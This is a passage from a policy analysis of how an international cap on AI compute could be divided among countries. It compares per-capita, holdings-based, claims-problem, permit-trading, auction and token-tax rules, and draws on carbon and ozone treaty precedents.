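Timing matters more for compute than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whichever year it enters the atmosphere, so Raupach and colleagues could divide one long-run total and ignore the timing of emissions. If the cap stayed frozen for 20 years, straight-line convergence would give India about as many permits in total as a permanent equal blend, but most would arrive in the second decade. If AI speeds up growth, India could be far behind by then. Poor countries would also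 have to trust future governments to keep to a 20-year convergence schedule.

### Dividing only the growth

Governments could instead promise that nobody will have to switch off a chip, and divide only the permits that they add later. Let h_i be the permits that country i needs for its existing chips, p_i its share of world population, C_0 the cap at the start and C_t the cap after t years:

permits for country i = h_i + p_i × (C_t − C_0)

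Dividing by C_t gives the blended formula with w = C_0 / C_t, so the weight on existing holdings falls automatically as the cap grows. Once the cap has doubled, w is 0.5 and every country has the share in the middle column of the first table, such as 38.1% for the United States and 9.4% for India.

The next table shows how long it would take India and sub-Saharan Africa to reach half of an equal per-capita share, which is 8.9% of the cap for India and 7.75% for sub-Saharan Africa. In the rows for need, the income-weighted formula with a floor of 15 minutes a week gives India 21.0% of the new permits and sub-Saharan Africa 36.1%.

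| Country or region | How the growth is divided | Cap grows 2% a year | Cap grows 10% a year | Cap doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | By population | 32 years | 6.7 years | 11 months |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | By population | 35 years | 7.2 years | 12 months |
| India | By need | 25 years | 5.3 years | 9 months |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | By need | 12 years | 2.5 years | 4 months |

If the cap were frozen, any permit for India would have to come from a chip that somebody is already running. Raising India and sub-Saharan Africa to half of an equal share would take 15.6% of the cap from other countries. Under a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents, that is 7.8 million, or about $230 billion of chips. If the cap grew, India and sub-Saharan Africa could receive new permits instead. In a year when the cap grows by 10%, the American share could fall from 72% to 65.5% without the United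 States losing any permits. In a year when the cap doubles, the American share could fall to 36%.

Even under a frozen cap, permits could be reassigned as chips wear out. Suppose a chip works for five years and a fifth of the stock retires each year. If governments handed out the freed permits by population, shares would become equal per person in five years without anyone having to switch off a working chip. In practice, many chips would retire at about the same time, since most of the world's AI chips are less than a year old. Moving to equal shares is harder for carbon. Raupach and colleagues estimated that power stations, vehicles and other equipment already in use would consume about half of the world's remaining quota for 2°C before they wore out. In North America, Europe and China, those committed emissions exceeded the region's whole quota under equal per-capita sharing.

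Dividing only the growth would still be a large concession by the United States. If the cap doubled in a year, American permits would rise by 6%, from 72 units to 76.2. If the cap grew by 10%, they would rise by 0.6%. American companies have been adding chips far faster than that, so the rule would protect their existing chips but not the ones they planned to buy.

It would also still encourage countries to race to install chips before the counting date, because each chip in place on that date would bring its country one permanent permit. Using a past counting date would prevent this, as it would under plain grandfathering, and so would ending the protection when the chip wears out.

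### Does a blend just hide the choice of weights?

Critics can say that a blended formula settles nothing, because governments that disagree about whether holdings or population should count will disagree about w instead, each arguing for the value that suits it. Changing w by 0.1 moves 6.8 units, or about $100 billion of chips, to or from the United States. Duro, Giménez-Gómez and colleagues (2022) make this complaint about carbon formulas in *Allocating remaining carbon budgets and mitigation costs*. They argue that negotiators choose indicators strategically because the result depends on which ones go in. The drafters of the IMF's first quota formula did much the same.

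One response is to take the choice away from negotiators. *National carbon reduction commitments* divides the burden of cutting emissions by purely statistical methods, which its abstract describes as free of normative judgement about the right criteria. But choosing to use a statistical method is itself a normative judgement, and the countries that lost by it would probably object on that ground.

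A formula with a visible weight is easier to argue about than a list of 190 national shares. Raupach and colleagues point out that a country can test its own demand by asking whether the world total would be acceptable if every other country followed the same principle. An American negotiator who wants w = 0.9 has to accept that the rule gives Saudi Arabia and the UAE more per person than India. If India's negotiator wants w = 0, he or she has to explain what happens to $1 trillion of American chips.

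The weight can also be based on a reason. When governments divide only the growth, w comes from a promise to leave existing chips running, and people can debate whether that promise is fair. A value of 0.5 that both sides accept because it lies halfway has no such justification. It may still be worth accepting if the alternative is no agreement, but the agreement doesn't show that 0.5 is fair.

### When claims add up to more than the cap

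Some economists try to avoid weights by treating the division as a claims problem. The standard example is a bankrupt company that owes its creditors more than it has. Let E be the amount available and c_i the claim of country i, where the claims add up to more than E. Three common rules are:

- Proportional division: country i gets λ × c_i, so everyone receives the same fraction of their claim.
- Constrained equal awards: country i gets c_i or μ, whichever is smaller. Everyone receives the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed.
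- Constrained equal losses: country i gets c_i − μ, or zero if that is negative. Everyone gives up the same amount, except that nobody goes below zero.

In each case λ or μ takes the value that uses up E exactly.

Suppose the United States, China and India must share the 83 units they hold today. The United States claims its present 72. China claims 20, roughly its share of world output at purchasing power parity, and India claims 18, roughly its share of world population. The claims total 110, 27 more than are available. The table also shows the result if only 50 units are available. Its last row uses the Talmud rule, named after the collection of Jewish law that inspired it. If there are too few units to cover half of every claim, the rule applies constrained equal awards to the half-claims. Otherwise, it gives each country half its claim and divides the remaining units by constrained equal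 losses.

| Rule | US, of 83 | China, of 83 | India, of 83 | US, of 50 | China, of 50 | India, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 54.3 | 15.1 | 13.6 | 32.7 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Constrained equal awards | 45 | 20 | 18 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Constrained equal losses | 63 | 11 | 9 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Talmud | 63 | 11 | 9 | 31 | 10 | 9 |

With 83 units to divide, constrained equal awards meets China's and India's claims in full and leaves the whole shortfall to the United States. Constrained equal losses cuts each country's claim by 9 units, which is an eighth of the American claim and half of the Indian one. With 50 units, constrained equal losses gives everything to the United States.

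Giménez-Gómez, Teixidó-Figueras and Vilella (2016), in *The global carbon budget*, applied these rules to carbon. They used the UN climate panel's most fossil-heavy scenario to represent regions' claims between 2000 and 2050, which totalled 2,736 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes are below.

| Region | Claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
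|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1,049 | 383 | 250 | 570 | 283 |
| Rich countries (OECD members in 1990) | 768 | 281 | 250 | 290 | 283 |
| Africa and Latin America | 619 | 226 | 250 | 140 | 283 |
| Countries undergoing economic reform | 300 | 110 | 250 | 0 | 150 |

They recommend the Talmud rule because it was the only rule that satisfied all seven principles they tested. For instance, it gives the same result whether negotiators divide permits or cuts, and it ignores any part of a claim that exceeds the whole budget.

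Two of the same economists reached a different conclusion two years later. In *The allocation of CO2 emissions as a claims problem*, Duro, Giménez-Gómez and Vilella (2018) compared seven rules across five regions. They used more moderate claims and added measures of equality and stability. Constrained equal awards usually did well, and so did a rule that first gives every region the amount of the smallest claim, then divides the rest in proportion to each region's unmet claim. They thought large emitters might accept the second rule more readily. Constrained equal losses again did badly. In one middle scenario, with a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, it gave nothing to Latin America, to the Middle East and Africa, or to the reforming economies.

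These economists call their approach neutral because governments would agree on general principles and then accept the resulting numbers. But the favourite changed between 2016 and 2018, which suggests that the choice of principles affects the result in much the same way as the choice of weights. A negotiator can also use a spreadsheet to work out which result each principle leads to.

Governments could also easily inflate their claims. If India doubled its claim to 36, proportional division of the 83 units would give it 23.3 instead of 13.6. The carbon studies used published forecasts, but governments would submit their own figures, and the rankings that count unbuilt data centres show how large those figures could get. A treaty would need a rule for which claims are valid, and negotiating that rule would reopen the original argument about holdings, population, output and need.

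Equal awards also treat each claimant alike whatever its population. In the carbon table, Asia gets the same 250 billion tonnes as the reforming economies, which have far fewer people. Under constrained equal awards, a region that splits in two can change what the others receive, contrary to what Giménez-Gómez and colleagues write. If the United States split its claim into two claims of 36 when 50 units were available, each of the four claimants would get 12.5. The United States would then get 25 units instead of 16.7, and the European Union would have a similar incentive to claim as 27 separate countries.

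Claims also change once a division takes effect. In the carbon model in *Allocating CO2 emissions* (Heo and Lee, 2022), a country's permits affect its income, and its income affects what it claims in the next period. Compute allocations could affect later claims in the same way, so governments would have to decide whether to accept new claims at each revision or hold countries to their first ones.

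### The Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment

Governments have adopted phased rules before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals, and poor countries didn't want the limits to keep them from adopting refrigeration.

The treaty's answer is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and related chemicals per person could delay its cuts by ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs". During the delay its use could grow, but not above 0.3 kilograms per person. When the cuts began, they started from this baseline:

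baseline for country i = the smaller of its average use in 1995–97 and 0.3 kg × its population

One option combines grandfathering with a per-capita rule. Past use sets the baseline for a country with low consumption, and population sets an upper limit for a country that expanded quickly during the delay.

In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced the older chemicals. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, though they don't damage the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment gives different groups of countries different baselines and dates. The table takes the baselines from the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* and the final cuts from its tenth-anniversary briefing, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

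| Group | Baseline: average HFC use in | Plus this share of the baseline for HCFCs, an older chemical | Freeze | First cut | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 15% | – | 10% in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | 65% | 2024 | 10% in 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India | 2024–26 | 65% | 2028 | 10% in 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

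UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists the ten hot countries: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf. The Ozone Secretariat explains that they got more time because some alternatives to HFCs work less well in extreme heat.

Negotiators set the developing countries' base years in the future, which seems to give those countries a reason to use more HFCs until then. World use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, and four years of growth at that rate would raise a baseline by 46–75%. The extra allowance for HCFCs served a similar purpose, because many countries were still switching from HCFCs to HFCs and expected to need more HFCs. The results so far are still good. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. HFC use in developing countries began to fall in 2023, a year before most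 of them had to freeze it.

A later baseline would be much more dangerous for compute, because India's stock of chips quadruples each year under the growth rates assumed earlier, and a baseline four years later would be 256 times as high. The per-person ceiling would suit compute better. Governments could let any country below, say, half of the world average per person add chips freely until it reached that level. They would have to leave room for this in the cap, because India and sub-Saharan Africa alone could add 15.6 units at today's total.

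The ozone treaties set no world total for countries to divide, so growth in India's use didn't require a matching cut in America's. They also avoided the question of fair permanent shares. CFC use was heading towards zero everywhere, and under Kigali each country's limit eventually falls to 15–20% of its own baseline, with no convergence on equal use per person. An inference cap would have to divide inference among countries whose people want to keep using it.

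Funding from rich countries made the schedule acceptable to poor countries. Under Article 5, poor countries' ability to comply depends on rich countries providing finance and technology. If that support falls short, a developing country can formally report that it can't meet its obligations, and the treaty's non-compliance procedure stops until the parties have considered the case. The Multilateral Fund pays for new equipment, training and regulation, and its members add money to it every three years. By October 2026 it had approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries.

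Donors have become less generous. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* puts the previous top-up at just under $1 billion, the largest ever. For 2027–29, the treaty's technical panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this amount adequate, though it is only 41–57% of the panel's estimate.

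Several of these features worked because substitutes were available at a reasonable price. Refrigerators can run on other gases, so a country could give up CFCs and still keep its vaccines cold. The substitutes made deep cuts possible and kept the fund's costs low. They also gave the ten-year delay a purpose, since poor countries could wait for others to develop the alternatives. Where substitutes worked less well, as in hot countries, the treaty had to allow more time. The per-person ceiling, the separate baselines and the link between money and obligations depend much less on substitutes, so a compute treaty could borrow them.

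The closest substitute for compute is a more efficient model, which can give the same answer with fewer chips. Efficient models would help a country with few permits provide basic services, but companies with many permits would use the same models to run more agents, so the gap in what countries could do would remain. A fund would also need far more money than the $695 million agreed in Kigali, which would buy about 23,000 H100s, less than half of the ceiling Washington set for India in 2025.

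## Does the first division matter if shares can be traded?

A country with spare permits could sell them to one that has too few. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, permits in such a market end up with the same users however governments first divided them, so the first division affects only who pays whom. The British economist Ronald Coase gave an early form of this argument in 1960, when he said that if bargaining costs nothing, people will put a right to the same use whoever owns it at the start. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) proved a version of this for pollution permits.

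A company that uses a permit it already has gives up the market price it could have sold it for, which is the same amount a company without one would have to pay. Either company will therefore use a permit only if it is worth at least that much to them. Free permits make a company richer, but they don't change which uses of a chip are worth the price.

The result holds only if no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price, trading is cheap, and everyone is free to trade. Holders must also be willing to sell when the price is right.

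### An example with two countries

Suppose the cap is 100,000 permits, each covering one H100-equivalent for a year. Country A is rich and has a fifth of the people, and country B has the rest. If p is the yearly price of a permit in thousands of dollars, the two countries want this many thousand permits:

A: 110 − 10p

B: 80 − 20p

At price p, A and B together want 190 − 30p thousand permits, which equals the cap of 100,000 when p = 3. At that price, A uses 80,000 permits and B uses 20,000.

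| | Grandfathering | Equal per-capita shares |
|---|---|---|
| A's first allocation | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| B's first allocation | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Price of a permit | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Trade | B buys 10,000 | A buys 60,000 |
| Yearly payment | B pays A $30 million | A pays B $180 million |
| Final use, A and B | 80,000 and 20,000 | 80,000 and 20,000 |

Changing the rule makes B $210 million a year better off but doesn't change where inference runs. Equal shares with free trade would therefore not lead to equal use of AI, since A would still run four-fifths of the inference. B would have money instead, which it could spend on AI or on other things, such as nurses.

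The example assumes that the payments don't affect demand. That is reasonable for companies, but a poor country that received a lot of money might well buy more AI with some of it. So even in an ideal market, the first division could matter somewhat more among countries than among companies.

### When one country can move the price

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market with one large permit holder. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, sets out the main result: the large holder has no reason to manipulate the price only if its first allocation exactly matches what it would use in a competitive market. With a larger allocation, it sells too few permits in order to keep the price up. With a smaller one, it buys too few in order to keep the price down. A large buyer stops when:

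value of one more permit = price + (permits bought × price increase caused by one more)

Under equal per-capita shares, A would stop buying at 45,000 permits instead of 60,000. The price would fall to $2,250 and A's bill to $101 million, even though A would still value another permit at $4,500. Under grandfathering, A would sell 7,500 permits at $3,125 each. A would use 82,500 permits under grandfathering and 65,000 under equal shares, so the first division would now affect where the computing happens.

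The United States would be in A's position. If governments divided today's 100 units by population and every country wanted to keep its present chips running, countries with too few permits would need to buy permits for another 68.2 units, and the United States would need 67.8 of those. The sellers would have some power too, since India alone would hold about a quarter of the spare permits.

Leaving the trading to companies wouldn't remove this problem. Montero points out that a government can still act like one large trader, for example by taxing permit exports to push the price up or subsidising cleaner technology to push it down. For compute, the United States could tax purchases of foreign permits, and India could tax permit sales abroad.

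A dominant buyer might do only modest damage. In his earlier thesis, Hahn (1981) studied a possible market in sulphur permits in Los Angeles, where the largest company would hold 20–44% of the permits even after holding back its purchases. He estimated the efficiency loss at 0–10%. But the United States would be a far more dominant buyer of compute permits than that company would have been of sulphur permits.

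Economists also have trouble predicting what a few large traders will do. The standard model depends on many small traders to set the price. In one of Montero's examples, which has almost no small traders, the model predicts that there will be hardly any trade and that costs will be twice as high as if the large traders bargained. Montgomery begins with a similar problem in earlier work by Kenneth Arrow. Each of Arrow's pollution markets had one buyer and one seller, and nothing pushed them towards a competitive price.

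Bargaining would matter most on the first day of a cap set at the current total, when there would be exactly as many permits as chips. A chip owner without permits would pay up to whatever a chip earns above its running costs, because an idle chip earns nothing. A country without chips would accept almost any price, because its permits would otherwise go unused. The price could settle anywhere between these two limits.

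Letting countries save permits for later years would help the sellers. If permits expired every December, India and African countries would be under pressure to sell cheaply in November. In Montero's numerical example, a single large buyer can lower the opening price by only about 4%, because sellers hold on to their permits until it recovers, while a single large seller can raise the price by 55%. But saved permits would let the world exceed the cap in a later year, which would defeat the purpose if the cap is there for safety.

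### Trading costs, security limits and reluctant sellers

Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, examined whether final use was independent of the first division in existing permit systems. They found support for this independence in some systems but not in all. They say it can fail because of trading costs, holders that don't try to minimise their costs, or allocations that depend on what holders do, as well as market power.

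Trading costs leave more permits with the countries that first received them. If each sale in the two-country example cost $600 in fees, legal work and checks, A would use 84,000 permits under grandfathering and 76,000 under equal shares. Real markets can work much less well than this example. In the early 1980s, the gains from trading pollution rights on the Fox River in Wisconsin looked large, but Montero reports only one documented trade.

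An electronic exchange could keep the cost of trading each permit low, but small states would still face fixed costs. Tuvalu's per-capita share would be about 60 permits, worth $180,000 a year at $3,000 each. That might not cover the lawyers and officials needed to sell them, so small states would probably have to sell through a joint office.

Security rules could split the market. Suppose every country except China refused to buy Chinese permits. Under a per-capita division, the other sellers would have 61 spare units for buyers who wanted 68.2. Chips equivalent to about 3.6 million H100s, worth roughly $108 billion, would have to stop running, while China held spare permits it had too few chips to use. The permit price outside China would rise, and the other sellers would gain.

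Governments might also think that a chip is more dangerous in some countries than in others. Montgomery showed that when the harm from pollution depends on where it occurs, one-for-one trading minimises costs only if the first division meets very restrictive conditions. Regulators could require a buyer in a high-risk country to hand over two permits per chip, but somebody would have to decide which countries were high-risk. Such decisions can cause a lot of resentment, as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

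Some governments won't want to sell. India might keep its full 17.8 units for data centres it hoped to build, which would take 16.8 units off the market and leave a similar amount of foreign capacity idle. Governments keep oil reserves and farmland for reasons that have little to do with this year's price. Selling permits one year at a time would make the decision easier, because India could stop selling when its own data centres were ready. Long contracts are riskier because a government short of cash could sell twenty years of permits cheaply and leave its successors with none. A treaty could limit how far ahead a country may sell.

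### A permit market for companies

*AI Cap-and-Trade* contains a detailed proposal for trading inference allowances, but it divides them among companies rather than countries. Bornstein and Bedi want AI to become more efficient, which would reduce emissions and make it easier for academics and small companies to compete. Each year, a governing body would give allowances to every company above a certain level of computing. They would be free so that companies didn't move to countries without a cap. The allowances would cover only inference for consumers, because Bornstein and Bedi think a limit on training would harm research. Companies could sell or save spare allowances, and any company that exceeded its allowances would pay a heavy penalty.

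Regulators could grandfather the allowances by scaling down each company's past use, but Bornstein and Bedi prefer a benchmark. The allowances for company i, A_i, would then be:

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

O_i is the company's output, measured in FLOP and perhaps averaged over two years. B is the energy that a reasonably efficient company would use per FLOP. C_i is an adjustment, normally 1, which regulators could raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish violations. If the company actually uses E_i of energy per FLOP, its allowances cover F_i = A_i / E_i FLOP.

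For example, suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing and the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy per unit of computing. Each company gets 90 allowances. If one needs 80 units of energy and the other needs 100, the first can sell 10 allowances to the second.

The benchmark formula doesn't limit the total number of allowances. If both companies tripled their computing, each would get 270. A real cap would also require scaling everyone's allowances down to fit it.

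Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies would do less computing under their scheme. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss of x^(−k) from imperfect performance, and pays a for each FLOP. If b is the permit price per FLOP, the company's best choice is:

without permits: x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

with permits: x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, computing falls from 1 to 0.5. The free allowance, F_i, doesn't appear in either line. It affects only how many permits the company buys or sells, so the proof contains Montgomery's result for a single company.

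The proof assumes that the permit price is positive, fixed and beyond the company's control, and that costs rise in proportion to use. It also assumes a single year, with no saving of permits for later. It doesn't derive the price from the number of permits. If regulators gave out too many permits, as governments did under Kyoto, the price could fall to zero and computing wouldn't fall.

It also treats the free allowance as fixed, but under the benchmark formula a company that computes more gets more allowances. Suppose each extra FLOP earns the company allowances for 0.9 FLOP. The company then effectively pays a tenth of the permit price, and its computing falls by 12% instead of 50%. Hahn and Stavins warn about allocations that depend on behaviour, as this one does.

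If states held the shares instead of companies, a benchmark would favour countries with the newest and most efficient chips, above all the United States. Companies would have fewer places to move to avoid the cap, because a worldwide cap would cover every member. But a regulator can fine a company much more easily than a treaty body can fine a government, and governments may turn down profitable sales for military or political reasons. Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge that the United States treats AI dominance as a matter of national security. Their scheme would work better as a way for each government to divide its national share among the companies on its territory.

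### Renting foreign data centres

Countries already trade compute by renting it. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes a "Compute North" that holds the advanced chips and a "Compute South" that has to rent them. Under a cap, the rent would include the cost of permits. A permit at $3,000 a year comes to about 34 cents an hour.

Suppose Kenyan companies rented 10,000 H100-equivalents in Virginia, and the cap counted chips by location. Their bills would include about $30 million a year for American permits. Under grandfathering, that money would stay with the American holders. Under equal per-capita shares, Kenya would receive about 350,000 permits for its 57 million people. It could sell them to American data centres for around $1 billion a year, and Kenyan companies would rent a small part of the computing those permits allowed.

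Renting makes access to AI less dependent on where permits end up. In the two-country example, B uses only 20,000 permits at home, but its people could also be customers of A's data centres. Renting also lets companies trade compute across borders every day without their governments negotiating each deal. Governments can still interrupt that trade, as Washington's November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers shows.

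### How much would the United States pay?

A country that runs more compute than its share allows would pay each year:

payment = permit price × (permits used − permits received)

No market price for permits exists, so the calculation assumes one. The middle price in the table, $3,000, is half the $6,000 annual cost of a $30,000 H100 that lasts five years. The table also assumes that the cap is 50 million H100-equivalents, that the United States keeps all its 36 million running, and that it can buy every permit it lacks at a single price.

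| How governments divide the cap | Permits the US must buy | At $1,000 | At $3,000 | At $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half existing shares, half population | 17.0 million | $17 billion | $51 billion | $170 billion |
| GDP at market rates | 23.0 million | $23 billion | $69 billion | $230 billion |
| Population | 33.9 million | $34 billion | $102 billion | $339 billion |
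| Need, with a 15-minute floor | 35.2 million | $35 billion | $106 billion | $352 billion |

With shares based on population and a price of $3,000, the United States would pay about 0.3% of its yearly output, or $300 per resident. That is roughly a tenth of what AI companies spend on new capital each year. India would earn about $25 billion, China $11 billion and sub-Saharan Africa $23 billion, or about 1.1% of the region's yearly output and $18 per person.

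The permit price is by far the least certain part of this estimate. In Hahn's study of Los Angeles, the estimated permit price varied more than tenfold depending on the air-quality target and the supply of natural gas. A compute permit would be worth very little under a loose cap, but it could be worth far more than the chip if the cap were tight and models did much of the world's skilled work. American companies would also run fewer chips if permits were expensive, so the highest figures in the table are probably too high for the prices shown.

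### Selling the permits at a world auction

Governments could avoid giving permits to countries at all. An international body could auction the whole cap each year and share out the revenue. If country i buys q_i permits at price p and receives a fraction s_i of the revenue, its net payment is:

p × q_i − s_i × p × C = p × (q_i − s_i × C)

This is the same payment as if the country had received a share s_i of the permits for free and then traded. At $3,000 a permit, the auction would raise $150 billion. The United States would pay $108 billion for its 36 million permits and get back $6 billion if the revenue were divided by population, leaving the same net bill of $102 billion. With an auction, countries would therefore dispute how to divide the revenue instead of how to divide the permits.

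Putting every permit on sale would solve the problem of reluctant sellers. Growiec and colleagues, who examine Plan A's permit sales, add that payment is harder to avoid when permits are sold before companies build anything than when existing chips are taxed. The disadvantages would fall mainly on poor countries, which would have to bid against American companies for any permits they wanted and trust the international body to keep paying them.

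Large bidders could still manipulate the price. Montero shows that a large buyer may do best to stay away from an ordinary auction, let small bidders buy the permits cheaply, and then buy from them. He proposes refunding part of what each bidder pays, so that its final bill equals the cost its purchases impose on the others. Every bidder, however large, then does best by bidding honestly.

He tests the design on five polluters along the Bío-Bío river in Chile. Their combined yearly costs fall from $11.7 million under a uniform pollution limit to $6.2 million. The refunds range from $38, for a small polluter with hardly any effect on the price, to almost $578,000. In a compute auction, the largest refund would probably go to the United States, leaving less revenue for other countries.

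### Taxing tokens where users live

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use that needs no national shares. A provider would pay a percentage of each customer's bill for tokens to the government of the country where the customer lives. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt.

Cloud companies would check the token counts. If they couldn't verify a count from the outside, the provider would pay a standard rate for that type of model, and if that also failed, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues say the first two methods are still unsolved research problems, so for now auditors would need access to the models' internal workings. Companies that run open models on their own chips would be even harder to tax.

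A token tax would do less for poor countries than an auction with revenue shared by population. Suppose each raised $150 billion a year worldwide. India would get about $27 billion of the auction revenue, before paying for its own permits. If each country's share of token-tax revenue matched its share of Claude use, India would get less than $9 billion, and some of that would come from Indian customers through higher prices.

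Under a cap, most of a token tax would come out of the value of permits if every country charged the same rate. Providers couldn't avoid the tax by selling elsewhere, and because the supply of inference is fixed, they couldn't raise prices without losing customers. For example, a tax worth $1,000 per H100-equivalent a year would reduce the permit price from $3,000 to about $2,000. Governments could leave the United States with its grandfathered permits and use token taxes to move part of their value to the countries where users live. This would work less well if business use stayed exempt, because providers would shift capacity to business customers. If only a few countries charged the tax, their users would pay most of it.

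The United States could resist such a tax, as it did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a large coalition, perhaps led by the European Union, would be harder to intimidate than a single country.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP because a company that halved the computation used for each answer would also halve its FLOP tax, though the answer would be worth just as much. Growiec and colleagues are more sceptical of a token tax because they expect it to raise little as automation advances and income shifts from AI software to chips and robots. But they model it as a tax on software income alone. Irwin and colleagues' version applies to the customer's whole bill, which also pays for the chips, so its revenue should fall less.

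## Which rule could governments agree on?

Permit trading would turn much of the dispute over shares into a dispute over payments, but no government has to accept either. A government has reason to join only if it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside it. What it can expect if it refuses is its outside option, and the test is:

value of its permits + value of lower risk − net payments > value of its outside option

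Lower risk is a reason for a country to sign only if its refusal would ruin the cap. Uganda would be about as safe whether or not it signed, so it would look mainly at permits, money and access to chips. If the United States refused, the cap would not make anyone much safer. A treaty can also make refusal less attractive. The MIRI draft, for example, would deny chips to non-members.

At $3,000 a permit, equal per-capita shares would cost the United States about 0.33% of its output a year. If American officials feared a disaster that would destroy a full year's output, they would break even on the payments if the cap reduced the yearly chance of that disaster by a third of a percentage point. Limiting AI would also reduce growth under any rule, and that loss may well be larger than the payments.

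### How outside options turn into shares

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will divide the gains from a deal. In the Nash bargaining solution, they choose the division that makes this product as large as possible:

(what A gets − A's outside option) × (what B gets − B's outside option)

If the benefits can be divided freely, each side gets its outside option plus half of what remains. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, and without it A expects 60 and B expects 10. The deal creates an extra 30, so each side gains 15, and A ends up with 75 and B with 25. A gets three times as much as B because it would have done much better without a deal.

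A country that can build frontier AI by itself is in A's position. Fear lowers what a country expects to get without a deal, and this changes the result.

| Situation | A's outside option | B's outside option | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is afraid | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Only A fears a race | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Only B fears a race | 60 | −20 | 90 | 10 |
| Both fear it equally | 30 | −20 | 75 | 25 |

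If only one country fears the other's AI, it will accept a smaller share of the cap to get a deal. If both are equally afraid of AI itself, for example of losing control of AI systems, their shares stay the same, but both gain much more from signing, so this fear mostly affects whether they reach a deal at all.

It's also possible that no deal would suit both countries. If A expected 95 without an agreement and B expected 10, a deal worth 100 in total couldn't satisfy them both. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the United States and China may be in this position. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he expects the United States to reject exactly those concessions. China would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because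 they can only show whether a country is keeping its promises.

Nash's solution also assumes that each side knows the other's outside option. Governments have to guess, and they have good reason to exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) write that mid-sized economies must choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and falling behind by avoiding them. They propose that these countries build frontier models together. In the reference table, the EU and the rest of the world together hold about 16 units, more than China, although American companies own some of those chips. But pooling helps more with training than with inference, because countries can share the cost of building one model, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users in each country.

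### Scoring the rules

The table scores each rule for six countries or regions. The scores are judgements based on the reference table, and no study has tested them.

- 3: the government would probably push for the rule.
- 2: it could sign without much else in return.
- 1: it would want something extra, such as money, chips or a right to buy permits.
- 0: it would probably refuse.

The scores assume that every government already wants some cap, that the cap starts at today's total and grows by 10% a year, and that countries can sell permits. Brackets show each country's percentage of the cap after ten years. The last rule leaves existing chips alone and divides new permits half by GDP at market exchange rates and half by population.

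| Rule | United States | China | European Union | India | Saudi Arabia and UAE | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, 2026 base year | 3 (72) | 1 (10) | 1 (4) | 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (0.1) |
| Equal per capita | 0 (4.2) | 3 (17.2) | 1 (5.5) | 3 (17.8) | 1 (0.6) | 3 (15.5) |
| GDP, market rates | 1 (26.1) | 3 (16.6) | 3 (18.0) | 1 (3.5) | 2 (1.6) | 1 (1.8) |
| GDP, PPP | 0 (14.8) | 3 (19.7) | 3 (14.1) | 2 (8.5) | 2 (1.8) | 1 (3.3) |
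| Need, 15-minute floor | 0 (1.6) | 1 (11.0) | 0 (2.3) | 3 (21.0) | 1 (0.2) | 3 (36.1) |
| Half holdings, half population | 1 (38.1) | 2 (13.6) | 1 (4.8) | 2 (9.4) | 1 (0.8) | 2 (7.8) |
| Convergence over 20 years | 1 (38.1) | 2 (13.6) | 1 (4.8) | 2 (9.4) | 1 (0.8) | 2 (7.8) |
| Growth only, by population | 1 (30.3) | 2 (14.4) | 1 (4.9) | 2 (11.3) | 1 (0.8) | 2 (9.6) |
| Growth only, by need | 1 (28.7) | 1 (10.6) | 0 (3.0) | 2 (13.3) | 1 (0.5) | 3 (22.2) |
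| Growth only, by output and population | 2 (37.1) | 2 (14.2) | 2 (8.8) | 1 (6.9) | 1 (1.1) | 2 (5.4) |

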